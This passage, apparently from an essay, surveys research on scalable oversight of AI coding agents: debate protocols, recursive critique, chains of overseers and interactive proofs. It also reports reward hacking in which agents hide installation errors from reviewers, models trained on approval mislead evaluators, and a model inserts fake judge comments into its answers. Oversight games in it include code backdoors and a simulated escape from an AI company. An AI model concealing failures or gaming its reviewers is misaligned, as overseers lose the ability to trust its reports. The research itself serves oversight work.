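Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, and that the task description may not contain everything the tests require. The date-counting task, with its hidden nine-day answer, was an example. But in a small check by METR, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

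### Were the maintainers' standards unwritten?

A maintainer may reject a change because it breaks a rule in the project's guide or because of unwritten context. Neither METR study recorded this distinction, but the 2025 results can be roughly sorted by it. The table covers the four changes that passed the tests, each of which could have several problems.

| Problem | Changes affected (out of 4) | Could someone have supplied the standard in writing? |
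|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 | Yes |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 | Yes |
| Formatting or type problems | 3 | Yes, and the agent's instructions told it to run the project's checks |
| Code that is verbose, fragile or hard to maintain | 2 | Partly |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | Unclear |

Ten of the 13 problems concern tests, documentation or formatting, and a project can write down its standards for all three. METR also considered both projects well documented and believed the tasks needed no private knowledge. In most of these failures, then, the agent seems to have had access to the standards it didn't follow. A critic with the project's guide and a checklist could probably catch many of them.

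But the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, so they could easily have missed standards that only the maintainers knew. In one task, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. Its version returned the list afterward, while the maintainer's returned nothing, and the two handled gaps in the list differently. Neither the instructions nor the tests covered these differences, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which behavior was right. The reviewer recorded no fault in the main function, though a maintainer might have objected immediately.

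In another task, the necessary information was available but easy to miss. The agent had to make a testing tool accept a new kind of type definition. A maintainer's comment said to handle it much like an existing kind and linked to the relevant code. The accepted solution first checked whether the user had set a custom rule for the type. The agent left out this check and failed two tests. The comment didn't state the requirement outright, but the agent might have found it by studying the linked code.

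Real maintainers reviewed the changes in the 2026 study, but its categories are too broad to separate written from unwritten standards. Maintainers could say that a change failed to solve the problem, broke other code or had poor code quality. The last category includes both violations of project standards and code that is merely too long. METR shows how often maintainers gave each reason only in a chart, but it reports that GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. METR gave the newer model no extra information about the maintainers' preferences, so at least some of what the maintainers wanted must have been general good practice or visible in the existing code. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

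Some of the maintainers' standards would be hard to write down because maintainers apply them differently. They refused almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, even though they rated those changes, on average, as 90 percent ready. METR attributes part of this to subjective judgment about the final details. Standards may also have changed since the first decision, or the first reviewer may have known something from a discussion that the second never saw. A critic that learned one maintainer's preferences perfectly could still raise objections that another maintainer would dismiss.

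The maintainers also explained their decisions in their own words. Researchers could compare those explanations with each project's documents to find which standards had not been written down. They could then give the agents those standards and have them try again, to see how many refusals a written rule could have prevented.

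## What happens when evaluation is split into parts that each see little?

A maintainer who receives twenty thousand changed lines can't read them all, even with a good critic. In recursive evaluation, several reviewers each judge one part instead, and a person or a fixed rule combines their verdicts. But splitting the work leaves each reviewer without the context in the other parts, even when nobody has hidden anything.

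Suppose one reviewer gets the new fee function, which adds the fees and rounds once. Another gets the code that prints invoices, which rounds each fee to the cent. Both pieces look reasonable. But on three one-dollar charges at 2.6 percent, the invoice lists three fees of three cents and a total of eight cents. Anyone with both files could notice this, but each reviewer has only one.

How well splitting an evaluation works depends largely on where a fault shows up. If the fault affects many parts, a few reviewers will probably come across it. If it sits in one part among thousands, they probably won't. If it lies in how the parts fit together, every reviewer can check their own part perfectly and still miss it.

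### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a nonprofit research lab, tested this with Roger Ebert's film reviews. One person, called an expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to undermine each step.

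In what Ought calls *factored evaluation*, no judge saw the review. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covers 49 arguments.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When the full argument was divided among judges, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. However, Ought picked the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. Under that rule, a step failed if roughly the most skeptical judge rated it below 23 percent. Two other rules applied to the same judgments gave 59 and 55 percent. Rejecting every claim would have given 51 percent. The choice of rule affected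 accuracy this much because judges disagreed widely about individual steps.

Ought then examined the mistakes under one of the less favorable rules, which let nine false claims through. In eight, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and could not use one to show that evidence was missing.

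Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats," meaning immature people in their twenties. Someone reading the whole review would have had little trouble working out their age, since one of them was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and hard to condense into a 200-character quotation.

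The same thing happened to true claims. In six of the 12 that the method wrongly rejected, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a critic conveys that a film is good by describing its scenes. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to help. Arguments with subclaims scored 69 percent and those with only quotations scored 65 percent, too small a difference to tell whether they do.

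### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI applied a similar idea to whole novels the following year. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The people who gave feedback during training hadn't read the book. At the lowest level they saw the passage being summarized, and at higher levels they saw the summaries from the level below.

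People who had read the books judged the finished summaries. About 5 percent matched the quality of human-written summaries. The rest usually covered important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context.

Some of this loss is built into the method. In a detective story, a broken clock in chapter two may seem like decoration. A person judging that chapter's summary has no reason to object if it omits the clock, and a person judging the next-level summary never learns of it. Even if both judge correctly from what they see, the final summary could fail to explain how the detective solved the case.

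### Faults that nobody can locate

Ought's opposing experts could see what was wrong with an argument. But in a debate about a hard enough problem, the honest side may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.

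Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit the problem to Beth Barnes, who encountered it in debate experiments in 2020. They illustrate it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty.

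Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. It splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual divisor. The opponent knows that at least one range does, but can't tell which. When the opponent challenges a range, the debater splits it into ten more and makes the same claim. If only one of the ten ranges contains a divisor each time, an opponent that guesses for six rounds has a one in a million chance of ending up in a range that contains one.

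In the prime-counting game, an honest debater could always say which half was wrong, because in the theory it had unlimited computing power. But with realistic limits, giving everyone the same material doesn't help, because neither debater can work out the missing fact.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is *prover-estimator debate*, which doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and how those chances fit together. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and labels that subclaim's estimate too high, too low or about right.

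At each level above the lowest, the protocol compares the estimator's figure for a claim with what its figures for the subclaims imply. At the lowest level, it compares the figure with a human judgment, which the theory again represents as a human-judgment oracle. The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the discrepancy if it named the direction correctly, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one.

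In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can assign each range a 90 percent chance of containing no divisor while also assigning certainty to exactly one of them containing one. These estimates are consistent, and together they imply that the number isn't prime. The prover can't locate the divisor either, so it can only pick a range and claim, for instance, that 90 percent is too low. If someone could check that range directly, the prover would gain 10 points nine times out of ten and lose 90 points the other time, so the obfuscated argument earns it nothing on average, even though nobody has found the divisor.

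The estimator generally needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The proven bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

The new rules also give a dishonest estimator a way to attack good arguments. Suppose an honest prover offers a proof with 100 necessary steps. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each estimate is only one percentage point away from the truth, but together they imply that the whole proof fails.

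Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure this with ρ, the same measure of fragility that Li and colleagues use. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. ρ is again 4 for a majority claim that two thirds of the papers support, and it is 100 for the 100-step proof.

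An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With two levels, that is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but only one in a million when ρ is 100, and a reward that small provides very little training signal. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which affected its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects both.

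If the only arguments the prover can find are unstable, it loses even when it is right. The protocol therefore stays safe without stability but becomes less useful. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol would return no answer in these cases, and wouldn't be very useful if such cases made up a large share of the questions.

Everyone in this theory starts with the same problem. Buhl and colleagues assume that the final human judgments are reliable enough to reward correct answers. They also limit their proposal to technical questions about AI research and leave out questions that involve value judgments.

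For the payments patch, an estimator has one advantage over an ordinary critic, because it can express doubt without having an objection. Across many patches, it might learn that the claim "nobody outside the project depends on this" is false one time in ten. It could then give the claim a 90 percent chance of being true without knowing about the partner company. The 10 percent chance that the claim is false would be a good reason to ask the maintainer, provided the prover had listed the claim.

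### Judging other people's judgments

Evaluation can also be recursive without hiding anything. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique may be easier still. To test this, they had 32 people with bachelor's degrees work on multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered the questions. Others read two of these answers, critiqued them and chose their own answer. At the next level, people did the same with two critiques.

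Unlike Ought's judges, everyone had the question, any source text, and the work from the levels below. Each task had 64 questions. The last column of the table gives results for a majority vote among several critiques, which together took about as much work as one critique of critiques.

| Task | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
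| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but the last two columns are close. Critiquing the critiques tied with a vote in Chinese reading. It beat the vote by four points in mathematics and by less than three in the other three tasks, where one question is worth 1.6 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having more people work on each question. In the two tasks with a further level, accuracy rose again, to 67.2 percent in English and 93.8 percent in mathematics, compared with at most 63.3 and 91.2 percent for votes with the same total effort.

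Wen and colleagues also had people judge the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did. Reading a model's answers helped a great deal. On an English test, people scored 34.4 percent alone and 67.2 percent after reading two answers from the larger model, which itself scored 65.6 percent. Extra levels of critique helped less reliably. When people went one level beyond critiquing the model's critiques, their accuracy fell in three of four comparisons.

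When models did all the judging, extra levels usually added little. When both answers were wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model critiquing them found the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may do better. Still, a judge who has the source text can at least reject everything from the levels below, whereas Ought's judges had no text to consult.

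### Chains of overseers

In another version of recursion, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated the models with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

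They then calculated the chance that every link in the chain would succeed, using the best number of links for each game. If the first overseer starts 400 points of general ability below the final model, the estimates are:

- 51.7 percent for debate
- 13.5 percent for Mafia, a party game in which players look for a secret killer
- 10.0 percent for finding a deliberate backdoor in a program
- 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company

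The debate figure is the least impressive of the four, because a judge who picked sides at random would win half the time. All four figures are projections, since Engels and colleagues ran single contests and multiplied the fitted probabilities. They acknowledge that failures in a real chain might depend on each other.

The overseer's information differed from game to game. The headline debate result uses questions about common falsehoods, with no accompanying article. In the debates about stories, only the debaters had the text. In the backdoor game, the overseer had the whole program with its comments removed, but not the input that would trigger the backdoor. The Mafia players had all heard the same discussion, but only the killer knew who the killer was.

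The calculation gives each model a single rating for general ability, so it represents a capability gap better than it represents missing context. A stronger overseer may be better at spotting a backdoor, but greater ability doesn't supply information about what a partner company expects. If the maintainer checks only the weakest model in the chain, every model above it has to learn the rounding rule from the one below.

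### Random checks against fixed records

These methods all depend on judgments whose error rates are hard to know in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead builds a review from small checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a fault.

Its main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once. The organizer then picks one at random and asks the model to point to the relevant entries. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails however the model explains the overlap, because the organizer compares the entries with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule after one failure and accepts it after enough passes in a row.

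Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates exactly one. Each random draw has a 19 in 20 chance of missing it. After *n* independent draws, the chance of having missed it every time is 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 59 draws:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

Now suppose the schedule has no conflicts, but the organizer makes a mistake and fails a sound item 1 percent of the time. The chance that the schedule survives all 59 checks is

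0.99^59 ≈ 0.55

so this careful organizer would reject a perfectly good schedule almost half the time. If the organizer also overlooks 1 percent of real violations, it takes 60 checks to get below 5 percent.

Going through the list once would be better. It takes 20 checks, can't skip the violated requirement, and accepts a good schedule about 82 percent of the time. As with randomly picked sub-claims, a longer list with a single violation doesn't change this. In the paper's example of a schedule with 100 requirements, an organizer who does each check correctly 90 percent of the time needs 332 passes with random drawing, although checking every requirement once without error would show whether the schedule meets them all.

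Random checks are much more efficient when a fault affects many of the possible checks. The paper's other example is a large table of numbers that should be the product of two other tables. The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies both sides of the equation by it, and compares the results. Even if only one entry in the table is wrong, at least half of all such lists reveal it, so five checks done without error would miss a mistake at most one time in 32. A missed speaker conflict in a schedule, by contrast, doesn't show up when the reviewer checks other entries.

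Repeated checks also help only if the mistakes are not always the same. In 59 draws from 20 requirements, each requirement comes up about three times on average, and an organizer who misunderstands a room's opening hours may make the same mistake each time. The paper's guarantee allows errors to depend on each other, but it requires a limit on the error rate that holds whatever has happened earlier in the review. Such a limit would be hard to justify for an organizer who has already misread the requirement once.

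The paper doesn't test whether people can carry out these checks reliably. Its simulations use models on both sides and no fixed list of checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to hard science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6 to 9 percent of them. With an ordinary prover on a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32 percent of wrong first answers unchanged and 25 percent of right ones, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was right.

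### A requirement that isn't on the list

The calculation also assumes that the list is complete. Suppose the maintainer writes down 20 requirements for the payments patch and forgets the rounding rule. If the patch breaks that rule but satisfies all 20 listed requirements, it will pass all 59 correctly performed checks, and more checks against the same list can't reveal the violation either.

Adding the rule as a twenty-first requirement only raises the number of random draws needed from 59 to 62. Checking the rule is easier than remembering it. The protocol has the reviewer write the list of requirements before questioning the model, so that the model's answers can't influence what gets checked, but no step ensures that the reviewer remembers the rule.

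Some of what the maintainer knows, such as a preference for simpler code, can't become a requirement of this kind, because the guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, such as "rounds each fee to the cent." A requirement's accuracy also depends on the record it is based on. If the partner changed its software last week, the maintainer could check the rounding rule against the old specification repeatedly and get the same outdated answer.

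## What does a model learn from a reviewer who knows something different?

Training from feedback usually starts with reviewers comparing pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score, and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

σ(score(*a*) − score(*b*))

where σ is the logistic function again. Finally, the developers train the main model to write answers that score highly. The scores reflect only what reviewers chose, so any mistake the reviewers make consistently becomes part of the target. A model that raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure is *reward hacking*.

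### When the reviewer sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this training rewards when the reviewer sees only part of what an agent did. A run *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), but the reviewer sees only an observation *o*, such as a log. The reviewer considers which runs could have produced that log, gives each a probability *B*(*s*′ | *o*), and judges the log by the average:

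*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) × *G*(*s*′), summed over all possible runs *s*′

Ordinary training treats the reviewer's choices as if they were based on the whole run. With enough comparisons, it therefore recovers *G*_obs up to a constant, and the agent learns to do whatever looks best to the reviewer on average.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also turn off error messages during the installation, but a failure hidden this way loses 6 points because the reviewer dislikes having information withheld. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success.

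The log shows only the drivers both when the agent hides a failure and when it installs the drivers and stops. Suppose the reviewer thinks these two explanations are equally likely. A hidden failure is worth −5 and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the reviewer values this log at −2. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the reviewer can see that, so the reviewer rates it below the log that may hide a failure.

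| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the third row, even though this reviewer already suspects the trick half the time. Honest logging scores best only if the reviewer is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. For an honest patch description to score best, a maintainer would need to be about as suspicious of one that leaves out the failing refund test.

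### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure separately how much the reviewer overestimates and underestimates the agent's runs. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short of its true value, again with a minimum of zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its two errors are the averages over its runs.

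A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the reviewer. Hiding errors qualifies. The reviewer overrates half the runs by 3 points, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another if both its average underestimation error and its true value are lower. It gives the reviewer a more accurate picture but gives up too much true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

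This also happens in the CUDA example. Suppose an attempt succeeds only 10 percent of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, for 1 point. But the reviewer is now 90 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, and scores a silent log at −4.4. An openly logged attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the reviewer scores it accurately. Training therefore selects the attempt, and the agent keeps trying an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

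Making reviewers more suspicious therefore isn't a general fix. In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary training to the right policy. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors produces it only when the installation fails.

The main theorem covers every case in which what the reviewer sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Take one policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and another that looks best but isn't. Relative to the first, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason fits on one line, since for any policy

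apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the policy that looks best must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theory assumes that the agent can influence what the reviewer observes only by changing what happens. This makes oversight easier than it is with a coding agent, which writes the description of its own patch and so can mislead the reviewer more directly. The theory also allows for a perfectly rational reviewer who knows exactly how the agent behaves. Unlike real reviewers, this one would be right on average without looking at anything, because they could calculate how often a failure has occurred when the log shows no errors.

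### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to solve programming exercises. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
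|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer additional mistakes.

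Unlike Lang and colleagues' reviewer, the evaluators had nothing hidden from them. Those judging story answers could see the complete story but had only three minutes, which was too little time to take it in. Those judging programs had the task and the code for ten minutes and could run their own tests, but they lacked the time or skill to check the code thoroughly.

The programming results show how a model can learn a reviewer's habits. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the reward on two easy ones. After training, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which pushed evaluators toward relying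 on tests.

The story results have a more serious problem. According to the paper's list of training inputs, the reward model received the question, the options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The trained model became better at inventing evidence, as one would expect with that reward, but a developer who has the story would normally give it to the reward model.

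In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll conclude from the code that major bugs may explain much of the result, by making the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people. They are better evidence of what happens when the reward itself is missing context.

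### Working out what the reviewer believed

Developers who can't show the reviewer everything might still learn from the feedback if they know what the reviewer thought was happening. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Ordinary training then rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. If the developers know that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can conclude that grasping is good and reward real grasps.

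Lang and Forré describe a run by its features, such as whether the ball was grasped. The reviewer attaches some value to each feature, and two sums share those values:

- true value = Σ (amount of the feature really present × its value to the reviewer)
- feedback = Σ (amount the reviewer believes is present × its value to the reviewer)

Developers who know the features, the real amounts and the believed amounts can use the feedback to solve for the values, then put those values into the first sum.

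The feedback has to contain enough variety for this to work. Suppose a maintainer has only scored patches that they believe either pass the tests and handle refunds correctly, or do neither. They gave 10 points to the first kind and 0 to the second. These scores don't determine how many of the 10 points are for passing the tests and how many are for handling refunds. If the maintainer then gives 3 points to a patch they believe passes the tests but breaks refunds, passing the tests is worth 3 points and handling refunds is worth 7. Lang and Forré call a model of the reviewer's beliefs *complete* when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the true values of runs.

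Lang and colleagues had tried an earlier version with a simulated reviewer whose beliefs were known exactly. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four variants of the installation examples, while training that accounted for the reviewer's beliefs produced the right policy in three. The exception was the 50–50 CUDA example above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the feedback couldn't separate the values of those two outcomes. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback was ambiguous there too.

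Nobody has a complete list of the features a real person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that an inexact model can be enough if it is complete and can represent every set of true values and feedback that the exact model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

Developers can correct for the maintainer's ignorance of the failing refund test only if they know that the test failed and that the maintainer thought it passed. If they know that much, they can just show the maintainer the log. Modeling the reviewer's beliefs is more useful when showing the evidence wouldn't help, because the reviewer would misread it or couldn't get through it.

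It also helps little with the rounding rule. The maintainer who rejects the faster patch has a correct belief about the partner company. The developers are the ones missing a feature, and if their list omits "the partner's books balance", the method will attribute the rejection to something else.

### Averaging over facts the model never sees

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this opposite problem. It uses *hidden context* to mean any information that affects reviewers' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The term includes facts a person can see and the AI can't, but it is broader than reviewer-held context because it also covers who the reviewer is, what instructions they were following and plain inconsistency.

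Feedback can pass on a fact that nobody has stated. If every comparison came from projects where the partner needs fees rounded separately, the reward model would learn to score separate rounding higher. Problems arise when the fact differs between cases and the model can't distinguish the cases.

Let *x* be the faster patch, which adds the fees and rounds once, and let *y* be the patch that rounds each fee. Suppose that in 60 percent of comparisons nobody outside the project depends on the rounding, and in the other 40 percent a partner does.

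| | Share of comparisons | Value of *x* | Value of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner depends on the rounding | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| A partner depends on it | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

Each reviewer knows their own project and chooses correctly. *x* wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher than *y* by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The main model learns to round once everywhere, which gives an average value of 0.6. Always choosing *y* would have given 4. The learned scores would be the same even if *y* were worth 1,000 to the projects that need it, because a comparison records which patch the reviewer preferred but not by how much.

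A model that could distinguish the two cases would choose *x* in the first and *y* in the second, averaging 4.6 points. Always choosing *x* averages 4 points less. Only 0.6 of that loss comes from the missing fact, and the other 3.4 comes from counting preferences without weighing them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the information may not find out how to pay for college.

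### The link to Borda count

With two options, the learned ranking is a majority vote. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it follows *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally likely to appear.

Add a third patch *z*, which also rounds separately but is badly written. Reviewers without a partner rank the patches *x*, *y*, *z*. Those with a partner rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. The average points per reviewer are

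- *x*: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- *y*: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- *z*: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Now *y* comes first, even though reviewers still prefer *x* to *y* by 60 to 40. The outcome has changed only because the comparisons included a worse patch.

Borda count also gives reviewers a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who want *x* claim to prefer *z* to *y*, then *y* drops to 0.8 points and *x* wins again with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reviewers could misreport their preferences in this way to influence a model.

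Hidden context can be harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value, because the variation mostly cancels out. A fact that matters a great deal in a minority of cases doesn't cancel out this way, so it can distort the ranking.

Better processing of the same comparisons can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the rounding example, if *y* were worth 1 instead of 10 to projects with a partner, the averages would be 0.6 for *x* and 0.4 for *y*, so *x* would rank higher instead of *y*. Reviewers would still make exactly the same choices, so no method could tell from their comparisons which ranking is right.

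### Finding the disagreement

One remedy is to ask reviewers to rate each option instead of picking the better one. A standard statistical fit to accurate ratings converges on the averages, 0.6 and 4, so it selects *y*. But reviewers would have to use a common scale, and those with extreme preferences would have more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Their main proposal, *distributional preference learning*, keeps the comparisons but has the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, an answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the predicted probability that reviewers prefer *a* to *b* is

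Φ((μ_a − μ_b) ÷ √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. A wide spread is a sign that something the reward model can't see affects how people judge that answer.

They tested this on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which reviewers had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. When the model was trained on one kind at a time, the means explained 89 percent of the estimated variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. When it was trained on both, the means explained only 53 percent, a drop that revealed the hidden instruction.

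The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data made this mistake 25.1 percent of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its estimated scores made it 13.4 percent of the time. The distributional model was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, at 66.2 percent against the ordinary model's 68.2. They didn't train a chatbot with these scores.

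Caution works here because a harmful answer looks good by one standard and terrible by the other. It wouldn't settle the rounding example, in which both patches are sometimes worth nothing. Developers could still learn from a wide spread that reviewers disagree about rounding for a reason missing from the model's input. They would then have to find the reason and add it, or have the model ask for it.

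### Training by debate

Training by debate may also limit reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the reviewer's place.

One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, is trained both as a generator, which writes a solution, and as a critic, which responds to it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The baseline has no critic. The judge stays fixed throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

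| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training the baseline at its peak of 72.6 percent. As training continued, the baseline's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy held, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer.

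The baseline model learned the crude trick of inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90 percent of its solutions contained them 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

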